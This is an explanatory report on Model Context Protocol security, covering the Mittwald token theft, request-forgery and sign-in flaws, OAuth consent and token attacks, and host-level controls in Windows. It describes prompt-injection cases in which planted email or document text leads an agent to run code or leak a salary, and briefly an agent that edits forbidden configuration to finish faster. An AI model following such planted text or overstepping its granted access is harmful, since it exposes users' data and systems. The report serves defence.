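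*MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Pynt did not disclose its formula. If each server independently had a 9 percent chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one of ten was high-risk would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. This calculation leaves out pairs of servers that are high-risk only when combined, such as an email reader and a tool that runs code.

To include these pairs, let *a* be the share of servers that take in no untrusted text, *b* the share with no sensitive capability, and *c* the share with neither trait. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers have both traits between them is

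1 − *aⁿ* − *bⁿ* + *cⁿ*

The formula subtracts the sets that lack one trait or the other, then adds back those that lack both, because it has subtracted them twice.

Pynt reported that 72 percent of servers had a sensitive capability, 13 percent accepted untrusted input and 9 percent did both. Read literally, these figures count the 9 percent in both larger groups. The share of servers that don't accept untrusted input is then *a* = 0.87, the share without a sensitive capability is *b* = 0.28, and the share with neither is *c* = 0.24. With these values, the chance that ten randomly chosen servers include both untrusted input and a sensitive capability is only 75 percent.

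The result changes if the three groups don't overlap, so that 72 percent of servers have only the sensitive capability, 13 percent have only the untrusted input, and 9 percent have both. Then *a* = 0.78, *b* = 0.19 and *c* = 0.06.

| Servers | Independent 9% risks | Combined traits, overlapping groups | Combined traits, separate groups | Pynt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
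| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% | Over 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 92% |

Treating the groups as separate reproduces all five published figures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Combined capabilities therefore probably explain the whole difference between 61 and 92 percent. If the groups are separate, Pynt also described them misleadingly, since 22 percent of the servers would accept untrusted input, not 13 percent.

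The 92 percent is then the chance that ten servers picked at random from Pynt's sample have both traits between them. Users don't pick at random, though. A programmer is likely to want file access and a web reader, and may have both traits after installing two servers. The calculation also leaves out approval dialogs, sandboxes and limits on access tokens, any of which could stop an attack on a high-risk setup.

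Pynt's *State of MCP Security* shows that some combinations of servers are exploitable. In one case, an email led an agent to run code through a second server with no action by the user. Such cases support the advice to enable only the servers in use, but the number of servers is a poor guide to one person's risk. The GitHub server meets both of Pynt's high-risk criteria by itself, whereas a set of ten servers that take in no outside text does not.

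## The Mittwald breach: an honest server that was compromised

In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker benefited from the user's access token but never held it. In October 2026, an attacker stole customers' credentials directly from a remote MCP server and used them to compromise 56 projects. The server was a genuine one belonging to Mittwald, a German web hosting company whose customers are mostly agencies that build websites for others. Nothing published suggests that a model followed a planted instruction.

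Mittwald's customers manage their websites, databases and mailboxes in a control panel called mStudio. The MCP server let them do much of this through an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. The server's entry in Anthropic's Claude directory, *mittwald*, lists functions for editing domain settings, creating backups, and managing API tokens and the users allowed to log in remotely over SSH.

### From the first test to the shutdown

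Robert Meyer, Mittwald's managing director, published a timeline on the company's blog on 7 November, and the company added a page of questions and answers. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises both.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server, while administrators elsewhere are busy with PHP2Shell, an unrelated flaw in the programming language PHP |
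| From 23 October | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, identifies the MCP server as the way in and switches it off |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks affected projects, mStudio logins and SSH access, brings in outside investigators and informs the authorities |
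| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans find no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH access return |

The attacker had eight days between exploiting the flaw and losing access to the server. Mittwald says the attacker disguised the preparations as normal customer activity.

Mittwald has not described the flaw. It may have been in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*). A flaw in a library could also affect other companies' servers. The detailed account promised for the week of 9 November had still not appeared on 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*).

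By then, a second attack had exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website during the night before 12 November. Mittwald again closed mStudio and SSH access, this time until the following day. It found no sign that the attackers had reached internal systems. The MCP server was still offline and played no part in the attack.

### What the stolen tokens allowed

The attacker read session tokens, not passwords. A service issues a session token after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every action. The service treats anyone who holds the token as logged in, so a second login factor doesn't stop a thief, as Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* points out.

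Each token gave access to mStudio with the customer's own rights, including every project that customer could reach. An agency's token could give access to the websites of many clients who had never used an AI assistant. The figure of 56 is the number of projects, so it does not show how many customers lost a token.

Besides the token theft, some projects showed traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes, according to Cyberdine Systems, itself a hosting company. Mittwald contacted the affected customers individually and has found no customer data published online.

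The company's documentation had described a smaller risk. In its setup guide, Mittwald says access tokens expire after about an hour, suggests read-only default scopes, and assures users that the "impact is limited" if someone steals a token. A token with those scopes could not have given a thief the customer's full rights, and Mittwald has not explained the discrepancy. The server may have held a broader mStudio session while giving each AI application only a narrow token. If so, the scope a user approved would have limited the assistant but not an intruder in the server.

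### The claim that the attacker used AI

Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools because the logs sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin reports that Mittwald gave no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it had ruled out conventional scripts.

Speed is weak evidence here, since an ordinary script also works in seconds. The attacker first tested the flaw six days before exploiting it, which left plenty of time to write one. Logs showing that the attacker responded sensibly to unexpected errors within seconds would be stronger evidence, because a script can handle only the situations its author foresaw.

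### Many customers' credentials in one place

Stealing credentials from local servers means reaching each user's machine separately, but one flaw in a remote server can expose everyone who connects to it. Anyone could also get access to Mittwald's server by becoming a customer, as the attacker did.

The concentration is greater when one company runs servers for many developers. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found a weakness at Smithery, the marketplace mentioned earlier, which also runs other people's servers. According to French, a reporter at SC Media, one token with excessive rights gave access to about 3,000 servers. Smithery replaced the token and fixed the underlying flaw within two days of the report, and there is no indication that an attacker exploited the flaw before GitGuardian found it.

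A server can also expose one customer's data to another without a break-in. A bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management service, could have let one organisation see another's projects and tasks, according to AuthZed. Asana discovered the bug itself, also in June 2025.

Central control did help Mittwald respond by letting it switch off one server and cancel every token. Copies of postmark-mcp, by contrast, kept running until each user removed them.

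### Why the AI application could not detect the theft

A server that leaks tokens can still answer every request correctly. If a customer had asked Claude on 30 October for a list of projects, the host would have sent the call and the token to the genuine address, and the server could have returned an accurate list. A hash of the tool descriptions would have matched the one the host stored at approval. The host cannot see what else happens inside the server.

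The attacker could then use the stolen token in mStudio without going through the customer's AI application. Mittwald's *MCP Integration* says that destructive operations require confirmation, but an attacker logged in to mStudio does not trigger a confirmation dialog in the customer's copy of Claude.

A directory cannot provide this protection either. Anthropic warns users that it cannot verify that listed servers will work as intended or stay unchanged. The host can still reduce what a server receives by enforcing policies, such as limits on which servers may connect. Cyberdine Systems advises businesses to list their connections and remove any that someone tried and forgot.

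### Limiting the damage

Most of the effective measures are in the hands of the company that runs the server.

Short-lived tokens help most against a thief who copies them once and leaves. An intruder who stays in the server for eight days can collect new tokens as customers use it. Mittwald told everyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise, which suggests it feared the intruder had kept collecting tokens. Some customers may also have connected with API tokens, which last much longer than an hour and pass through the server with each request.

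Narrow scopes limit what an attacker can do with each stolen token. Red Hat recommends that the MCP server check the scope on every request and reject calls outside it. This check restrains an assistant that requests too much, but an intruder who controls the server may be able to skip it, so the service behind the server has to enforce the scope as well. Trend Micro recommends separate tokens for each user, which avoids the problem at Smithery, where one credential gave access to far too much. Separate tokens would not have been enough at Mittwald, where the tokens already belonged to individual customers and the attacker took many of them.

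An operator can also store tokens in a separate system that releases only the one needed for the current request. A flaw in the public-facing server might then expose the customers using it at that moment, but not everyone who has ever connected. Mittwald has not said how it stored its tokens.

Logs shorten an intrusion only if a person or program checks them in time. One address using the tokens of many unrelated customers would be worth an alert, even if each action looks normal alone. Mittwald's logs were good enough to reconstruct the attack afterwards, but the company took eight days to notice it.

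Quick revocation makes the stolen tokens useless. Mittwald cancelled all of them and blocked API keys as a precaution. Its setup guide had told customers they could revoke access by deleting the server from their AI application's settings. Deleting the server stops the application from connecting, but does not by itself cancel a token that a thief has already copied.

Even properly revoking a stolen token does not remove what the thief created or take back what they read while it worked. The company therefore told affected customers to look for SSH users and keys they had not added. Customers also had to replace the credentials stored in their projects, such as database passwords and keys for outside services.

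### Servers that fetch internal addresses

An attacker can misuse an honest server without taking any tokens from it. Many servers fetch a web page or document from an address that the model supplies. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, it may fetch something from its operator's internal network, which the person behind the request could not reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, makes the server a confused deputy whose authority comes from its position inside the network.

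Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports five cases disclosed by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin.

| Organisation | What the server trusted or failed to check | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The destination of requests from its database server | Fixed with lists of allowed and blocked addresses |
| JPMorgan Chase | Any address given to one of two fetching tools, although the other had an allowlist | Fixed |
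| Weaviate, a database company | The address settings of its Google module | Fixed by allowing only Google's own services |
| DINUM, the French government's digital directorate | Addresses supplied through the national open-data platform | Fixed |
| The city of Tangerang, Indonesia | The same type of flaw | Fixed |

The flaw in Google's software had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10 and affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Mohiuddin rates JPMorgan's flaw as medium severity. Five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had open findings. These disclosures describe what an attacker could have done, and Stanciuc reports no attack that used the flaws.

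Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The five cases fit the prediction, but a researcher who looks for one type of flaw will tend to find it, and five reports are too few to show how common it is. A broader scan by BlueRock Security found 36.7 percent of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable, according to CloudSEK, another security vendor.

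The JPMorgan case complicates the argument because the bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. A server for the same purpose could therefore work without the risky function, so MCP allows the mistake but does not force developers to make it.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a June draft of security guidance by the same researcher, states that the MCP specification defines no normative security requirements. That goes too far, since the specification has binding rules on signing in. Operators can in any case add a defence outside the server's code by running the server on a network with no access to internal systems.

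### Servers and tools that required no login

Strangers can access some servers without stealing a token. CloudSEK cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. Knostic checked 119 of them by hand, and every one listed its tools without requiring a login.

If those 119 were a random sample, at least 97 percent of the 1,862 would probably do the same. That percentage would not apply to MCP servers in general, because a server that requires a login before it answers is harder for a scan to recognise. Listing tools is less serious than running them, and some public servers, such as those that provide weather forecasts, have no reason to require a login.

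Other servers clearly need one. In May 2026 Trend Micro reported at least three exposed servers with a function that gave access to patient records. This exposure is a privacy failure even if nobody copied the records. Akamai reviewed about 300 official servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in those for three database products, Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba RDS. The vulnerabilities included missing authentication and data that anyone could read. Neither company's finding involved an observed theft.

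A missing login check can also expose a developer's own computer. MCP Inspector, the project's tool for testing servers, has a background process that starts local servers on request. Versions before 0.14.1 accepted these requests without checking who sent them, on the assumption that only the developer's own browser would send one. The security company Oligo showed in 2025 that a malicious website could use this to run programs on a developer's machine if the developer visited the site while the Inspector was running. The June 2025 fix requires a secret token for each session and checks which website a request comes from. Oligo did not report any victims.

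Attackers exploited a login flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway companies use to connect to many AI models and tools. Under some conditions, LiteLLM's login check failed and the gateway let the request through instead of rejecting it. On 2 September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, the first MCP flaw on that list, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). The listing confirms that the flaw was exploited but doesn't show how much damage was done.

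## Attacks during sign-in and the 2026 authorization rules

The Mittwald attacker stole tokens from customers who had already signed in. Signing in is also risky, because a client connecting to a remote server for the first time has to ask that server where the user should sign in. If the client trusts the answer too readily, a malicious server can run programs on the user's machine or collect credentials for a real account before the model has called any tools.

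### How a user signs in to a remote server

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store. The store is a remote server, and the assistant doesn't have a token for it yet.

1. The client requests the file without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document about itself.
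2. The client reads the document, which names an authorization service. This is the system that signs users in and issues access tokens, and it may belong to a different company from the server.
3. The client fetches the authorization service's details, including the address of its sign-in page and the address where clients collect tokens.
4. The client identifies itself and opens the sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in and approves a scope, such as reading files.
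5. The authorization service sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every request it sends to the file server.

These steps follow OAuth, a standard that many websites use to give an outside application limited access to a user's account. The code in step 5 travels through the browser, so another program might intercept it. Under a protection called PKCE, the client generates a random secret, sends only a hash of it in step 4, and sends the secret itself in step 6. An attacker who intercepts the code cannot get the token without the secret.

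OAuth developed in a setting where thousands of applications used one authorization service. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that MCP reverses this, since one host connects to many servers, each of which may have its own authorization service. A client can't carry a complete list of the correct authorization services, so it has to learn them from the servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes sign-in optional, and its rules apply only to servers that the client reaches over HTTP. Local servers are supposed to take their credentials from their environment, such as a key in the host's settings.

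### Three clients that trusted the server too much

Mcp-remote is a small program that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed that a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. The program took the address of the sign-in page from the server and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, without ensuring that the system would treat it only as an address. On Windows the researchers could run any command. On macOS and Linux they could start programs but had less control over what those programs did.

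If a user connected to a legitimate server without encryption, an attacker on the same network could get the same result by altering the server's reply.

Fifteen months later, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) described nearly the same mistake in Anomaly's coding agent, OpenCode. Both programs used the same package to open the browser. Someone had reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and its developers had since fixed it, but OpenCode still used an older release. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) records another case in the programming plug-in openmcp-client, from August 2025.

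The flaw in the official Python software development kit sent credentials to the wrong place but did not run code on the user's machine. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could name the attacker's own authorization service or supply false details for the user's real one. In the second case, the user saw and approved the genuine sign-in page, and the client then sent the attacker both the authorization code and the PKCE secret, so PKCE gave no protection.

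| | mcp-remote | OpenCode | Official Python kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | July 2025 | October 2026 | September 2026 |
| Assumption that failed | The sign-in address from the server is safe to open | The sign-in address from the server is safe to open | The server gives true details of the authorization service |
| What an attacker could gain | Commands on the user's machine | Commands on a developer's Windows machine, including its Linux subsystem | A token with the application's permissions in a real account |
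| Affected versions | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 |
| Severity out of 10 | 9.6 | 9.8, as proposed by its finder | 7.5 if no person takes part in the sign-in, 6.5 if one does |
| Fixed in | 0.1.16 | 1.18.33 | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, with extra steps for some applications |
| Known attacks | None at disclosure | None reported | None reported |

GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) shows that CISA recorded no exploitation of the mcp-remote flaw, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because CISA made that assessment on the day the flaw became public. The security firm Cycode, which reported the flaw in the Python kit, carried out the whole theft in a test.

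Although the OpenCode flaw has a near-maximum severity score, a developer had to start the sign-in to trigger it, and having the server in the settings was not enough.

Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 but did not treat it as a security problem. It presented the change as a cleanup of browser code, with no advisory or entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, so scanners do not flag the affected versions. The Hacker News reports that the company's policy considers servers a user configures to be "outside our trust boundary".

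That policy makes sense for local servers, which run code on the user's machine anyway, but much less sense for remote ones. Someone who adds a remote calendar server may be giving it access to a calendar but has no reason to expect it to run programs on their laptop. The server may also have been legitimate when they added it and changed hands later, like the expired domains in OX Security's study.

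Updating the software is enough to fix mcp-remote and OpenCode. The Python kit is harder to fix because the client must identify the right authorization service independently of the server. The new versions identify it before fetching any details and refuse a service that gives a different name. But applications that sign in without a person use credentials their developer obtained in advance, and only the developer knows which service those credentials are for, so upgrading has no effect until the developer also names that service in the code. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that category of warning by default.

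The Hacker News also advises developers to clear stored registrations once after upgrading, since older ones are not tied to any authorization service. If the client may have connected to an untrusted server, it advises them to replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens. The flaw may have been public for some time before the fix, because the blogger felixbillieres described what appears to be the same weakness while it was still unpatched.

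False addresses can cause harm even if the client sends no credentials to them. A client running in a company's data centre may have access to internal systems, and a malicious server can direct it to one of them in steps 2 and 3. This reverses the roles in the request forgery described earlier, because the server misuses the client's position in the network. The Model Context Protocol maintainers require developers of such clients to consider this risk. They recommend that clients accept only HTTPS addresses, refuse private network ranges and apply the same checks to redirects.

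### When a proxy reuses a user's consent

Some sign-in attacks do not involve the user's AI application. Many remote servers are proxies that pass requests on to an existing service, such as a file store or a payments platform. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that such a proxy typically has one shared identity at that service for all the clients that connect through it.

Suppose a user connects a legitimate assistant to a file service through a proxy. The user approves the proxy's access on the file service's consent page, and the service stores a cookie in the browser so that the page won't appear again. An attacker then registers their own client with the proxy and sends the user a link. If the user clicks it, the file service recognises the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy treats this as approval for the attacker's client, which then gets a token for the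 user's files.

The file service only ever had permission from the user to deal with the proxy. It couldn't tell the proxy's clients apart, so the proxy should have done so. The Model Context Protocol maintainers class this as a confused deputy problem, and it arises only if four conditions hold together:

- The proxy uses one fixed identity at the service behind it.
- Any client can register with the proxy automatically.
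- The service remembers the user's earlier consent.
- The proxy does not ask for consent separately for each client.

The required protection removes the last condition. A proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the other service. Its own consent page must name the client, the scopes and the address that will receive the result, which must exactly match the one the client registered. The proxy must also mark each sign-in with a random, single-use value, set only after the user has approved. If the proxy set it earlier, an attacker could use a prepared link to skip the consent page.

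Researchers have found this flaw in real software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes it in FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers. GitHub skipped its consent page for clients the user had approved before, and FastMCP did not check consent itself. Obsidian Security found ways to take over accounts with a single click in remote servers run by several well-known organisations.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Salt Security announced flaws at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service, which it did not name and which together have hundreds of millions of users. In each case an attacker could register a client automatically and then exploit a second weakness. At one service, the second weakness was that an existing approval for an official AI integration also worked for the attacker's client. EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in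 MCP Servers* notes that the announcement reported no attacks on users.

Yaniv Balmas, a vice president at Salt Security, said MCP had "changed who gets to take part" rather than created a new OAuth vulnerability. Companies used to know most of the applications that connected to their accounts, so a weak consent check was harder to exploit. Automatic registration exposed weak checks to anyone. A stricter host would not have protected these users, because the attack took place between their browser, the proxy and someone else's client.

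### Tokens meant for another server

A company's calendar server and payroll server may rely on the same authorization service. If the payroll server checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, it may accept an employee's calendar token. Whoever runs or breaks into the calendar server could then try that token on the payroll server. Dissanayaka considers this kind of confusion the most common sign-in weakness that attackers exploit in production, but gives no figures.

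The remedy is to issue each token for one server. The client MUST name the server when it requests the token, and the server MUST reject any token issued for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the token carries this restriction only if the authorization service supports it. The server must still verify in some way that it is the intended recipient.

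A server can also forward the client's token to another service, a practice called token passthrough. The file server in Dissanayaka's example might do this if it needs a separate storage service, because it is the easy solution. The specification forbids it, so the file server has to obtain its own token for the storage service. This adds work for developers, and many existing services were not designed for such an intermediary.

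The Model Context Protocol maintainers give several reasons for banning token forwarding. Services often apply request limits and monitoring according to who holds a token, and forwarding defeats those controls. The storage service's logs may show the wrong party as the source of a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If the file server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can send a stolen token through it to extract data. The protocol's guidance for the June 2025 revision already included a warning against forwarding.

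Neither rule limits what an intruder can do with tokens that a server legitimately holds. At Mittwald, the stolen tokens were valid for the system where the attacker used them.

### The authorization rules from 2024 to July 2026

MCP had no authorization rules at first. Each later revision added some (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

| Date of the version | Main changes |
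|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules, so each developer decided how to check users |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must request each token for a named server, and servers must tell clients which authorization service to use |
| 25 November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves, and mandatory PKCE with a strong hash |
| 28 July 2026 | Checks on who issued a response, credentials tied to their issuer, and automatic client registration deprecated |

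Before June 2025, a client that found no information about the authorization service would try standard addresses on the server, as the sign-in vendor Descope explains. Servers built then may still rely on this. Dhamsania warns that they probably contain assumptions the specification has since dropped, and revising the specification does not update existing servers.

The issuer check in the July 2026 revision is meant to prevent a mix-up attack. In this attack, a host uses two authorization services, an honest one and one run by an attacker. The attacker gets the user to sign in at the honest service while the client treats the sign-in as one at the attacker's service. The client then receives a genuine code from the honest service and sends it to the attacker to exchange. A longer draft of the Model Context Protocol maintainers' *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that PKCE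 does not help, because the client sends the attacker its secret together with the code.

Under the new rule, the client records the name of the authorization service before it opens the browser. The response includes an `iss` field with the name of the service that issued it, and the client compares the two names character by character. In the example, the client would have recorded the name of the attacker's service but received the name of the legitimate one, so it would have discarded the response without sending the code.

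Clients MUST compare the names when the response includes one, but authorization services only SHOULD include it. If a service sends no name and has not declared that it always sends one, the client continues without the check. A later revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the field compulsory.

The check also requires the recorded name to be authentic, as the Python flaw shows. A malicious server could supply details that named the user's real authorization service but gave the attacker's address for collecting tokens. The real service would have returned its true name, and the check would have passed. The API vendor Zuplo found the check in the newer line of the Python kit but not in version 1.29.0, and both lines had the flaw. An application that signs in without a browser receives no such response to check.

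Another July rule is closer to the Python problem. Tabata explains that credentials a client gets from one authorization service remain bound to that service, so the client must not present them to another. The project's own software did not reliably follow this rule for about six weeks, from its publication on 28 July until the kit's maintainers released their fix on 7 September, and developers elsewhere may take longer to comply.

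The revision also deprecates the automatic registration that the attacks on proxies relied on. In the preferred replacement, a client's identifier is a web address where the authorization service can read a description of the client. The service no longer has to store a record for every client that contacts it and can decide which web domains to trust. The old method remains available for compatibility, so a proxy that still offers it needs the consent checks.

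The replacement does not fully establish which program is requesting access, either. The draft acknowledges that an impostor running on the user's own computer can point to a well-known client's description, and the consent page will then show the well-known name. Authorization services MUST show the address that will receive the code, but for desktop programs that address is the user's own machine, whether the program is genuine or an impostor.

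### Why MCP dropped sessions, and what servers must now check

The maintainers redesigned MCP in July mainly to make it easier to run at scale. MCP was first built to connect one application to one local program (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), which can easily keep data from earlier requests. A popular remote server runs on many machines at once. Under the old rules, either every request in a session had to reach the same machine, or all the machines had to share session data.

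According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can now spread requests evenly across its machines using ordinary web equipment. This was one of the features developers had requested most, according to the maintainers' release post.

They chose OAuth for similar practical reasons, since large companies already run OAuth systems and employ people who understand them. Tabata argues that MCP needs no new model of identity, only consistent use of the existing one, and that the July changes mostly clarify established practice. The history of the flaws supports this, because mix-up attacks and careless consent checks were known problems in OAuth before MCP existed. The designers of a new sign-in scheme would probably have had to discover its flaws themselves.

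Critics accept the gain in scale but, like SecurityWeek, object that the change shifts security work to developers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, examines the handles that can replace sessions. Applications still need to remember things, such as a half-completed booking, so a server can give the model a handle, a short string that identifies the booking, and the model returns it with the next call. Because the handle is part of the conversation, hostile text might lead the model to reveal or replace it.

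A leaked handle is the valid credential Kale describes only if the server accepts it without checking who is using it. In a server with sign-in, every request must carry an access token, so the server can check that the booking belongs to the token's owner and refuse everyone else. The developer has to write that check, and the protocol works the same without it. A server without sign-in can't check ownership, so it should not keep anything private behind a handle.

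A task that runs for hours now outlasts any single connection, so the server has to tie the task's result to a user. Servers can also supply interactive pages, which the host displays in an isolated frame inside the conversation. If a server stores text from strangers and shows it on such a page without cleaning it, a script hidden in the text could run when someone opens the page. The frame limits the damage, but Kale warns that the surrounding application often has access to source code, files and other servers.

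Session identifiers in the old design posed a similar problem to handles. The project's guidance for servers with sessions warns that someone who obtains a session identifier can act as that session's user if the server accepts the identifier as proof of identity. It forbids servers to use sessions as proof of identity and requires those with sign-in to verify every request. Developers who followed this guidance have fewer changes to make than Kale suggests, but those who checked users only at the start of a session now have a serious security gap to fix.

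### What a valid token does not settle

The July rules are mostly for checking whether a token is genuine and who may use it where. Another criticism is that they leave the important decisions about an agent's behaviour to whoever builds the system. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by the authorization vendor Permit.io, argues that OAuth scopes cannot determine whether a particular action should go ahead at a particular moment. Permit.io has a commercial interest in this argument, but the GitHub demonstration supports it, because the assistant published a user's salary even though every token was valid.

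Dissanayaka defends MCP's rules and is an ambassador for the foundation that hosts the protocol, but concedes the same point. The user consents once, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. OAuth can show that the permission is valid, but it "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

Asking for extra permission only when needed reduces this problem but can also add to it. Under the July revision, a client that requests a new scope also includes the scopes it requested before, so that earlier functions keep working. If the user approves each request, the token gains permissions over a long task. An assistant that needed to delete one file in the morning may still be able to delete files when it reads a hostile document in the afternoon.

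Identity is also only partly settled. A client's identifier shows which program is making a request, but Dissanayaka points out that it does not authenticate a particular running agent. A company running fifty copies of the same assistant needs some other way to tell them apart in its logs.

Delegation becomes harder to trace with each additional service. The file server must use its own token for the storage service, so MCP's rules for the client's token stop applying at the file server. The request to the storage service may identify only the file server, not the employee who wanted the presentation. The two operators have to agree on how to pass along the employee's identity and who keeps the records. Otherwise, although the ban on forwarding tokens prevents one kind of confusion in the logs, they may still not show which employee a request was made for.

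Dhamsania goes further and writes that MCP never standardised how to prove who is calling, but the article's own table lists such rules from March 2025 onwards. A stronger criticism is that sign-in is optional and its rules cover one connection at a time.

Dhamsania recommends that companies with more than a handful of servers put a gateway in front of them all to verify tokens, limit scopes and keep a common log. Each server's developer then doesn't have to get every check right, but an intruder in the gateway could reach everything behind it. A gateway can also inspect only the calls that pass through it, while the host also has the user's request and can compare a proposed deletion with what the user asked for.

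## Policy enforcement in the host: Windows and Claude Code

Either the host or the operating system it runs on can refuse a tool call before it reaches a server. Microsoft has built such checks into Windows, where they can apply to many host applications, while Anthropic has built most of its checks into Claude Code, its coding agent.

### What Microsoft promised in May 2025

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that Windows 11 would support MCP and control the servers that used it. All traffic between clients and servers would pass through a Windows proxy that would apply policies and keep a log. Users would have to approve each pairing of a client and a tool. Windows would list only servers that met a security baseline, and it would isolate them and limit their privileges.

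To meet the baseline, developers would have to sign their code, give the package a verifiable identity, declare the privileges the server needs and submit its interfaces to security testing. A running server would not be allowed to change its tool definitions.

These requirements would only partly prevent attacks like tool poisoning, though Microsoft wrote that they would prevent them. A fixed definition stops a server from replacing a harmless description with a hostile one, as happened in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it doesn't help if the description was already hostile when the developer signed it.

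### What Windows does with a registered server

A public preview followed in November 2025. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a registry on each computer that host applications use to find local and remote servers. The proxy verifies which client is calling, applies permissions and logs the interaction. The feature is off until the user turns it on in Settings. Administrators can disable local or remote servers on a device, set a minimum security level and read the event logs.

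A contained server runs under a separate user account and Windows session. Desktop systems check file access by account, not by program, so running the server under a separate account lets the ordinary file checks protect the user. According to Microsoft, such a server has no direct access to the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows. It can still use the internet and run programs within its own session.

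Like any sandbox, these limits would have hampered the crypto servers but not postmark-mcp.

Windows grants file access to the host application, not to each server separately. A server declares which of the user's standard folders it needs, and Windows asks the user for permission when a host uses that server. Microsoft warns that once the user agrees, every server used by that host can read the files. If a user lets an assistant open the Documents folder for a file server, a weather server connected to the same assistant gets the same access, and the weather server can reach the internet. The separate account therefore keeps servers away from the user's files only until the user first grants permission.

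The preview therefore differs from the announcement in several places.

| Promised in May 2025 | In the preview |
|---|---|
| A proxy for all traffic between clients and servers | Present, for servers in the Windows registry |
| Approval for each client and tool, with control over single resources | A prompt on first access to sensitive information, with file access shared by all of a host's servers |
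| A registry limited to servers that meet a baseline | Present, but a user can lower the requirements in Settings |
| Isolation with declared privileges | Present for packaged servers, with open internet access |
| Tool definitions that a running server cannot change | The package of a contained server must include its list of tools |
| Security testing of interfaces | Not among the criteria listed in November 2025 |

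As of May 2026, Microsoft still marked the registry as a prerelease product that might change substantially.

### Servers that bypass the registry

Developers can distribute a local server as an MCP bundle, a single file that holds the server and its settings. Windows cannot contain servers installed this way. Microsoft keeps them out of the registry unless the user turns on an option called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". The option is reasonable for testing, but a user following a stranger's installation instructions might also turn it on.

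A larger gap, as Origin points out in an outside analysis of the feature, is that servers don't have to use the registry. A host can still start a server directly from its own settings, as with the crypto servers, and then neither the proxy nor the containment applies. An attacker who writes the installation instructions will choose the route with fewer checks, so the registry protects users only if their host refuses to start servers any other way.

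### Execution containers

In 2026 Microsoft added a second system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which does not depend on the registry. An agent's developer can declare which files and network destinations a task needs, and Windows enforces those limits while the task runs. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a Microsoft post from October 2026, explains why Windows enforces the limits: "An agent cannot be its own security authority."

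The post's example is a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but it may not change that configuration. If the model tries to edit the configuration, Windows blocks the edit, whether the attempt results from the model's own reasoning about the quickest way to finish or from hostile text.

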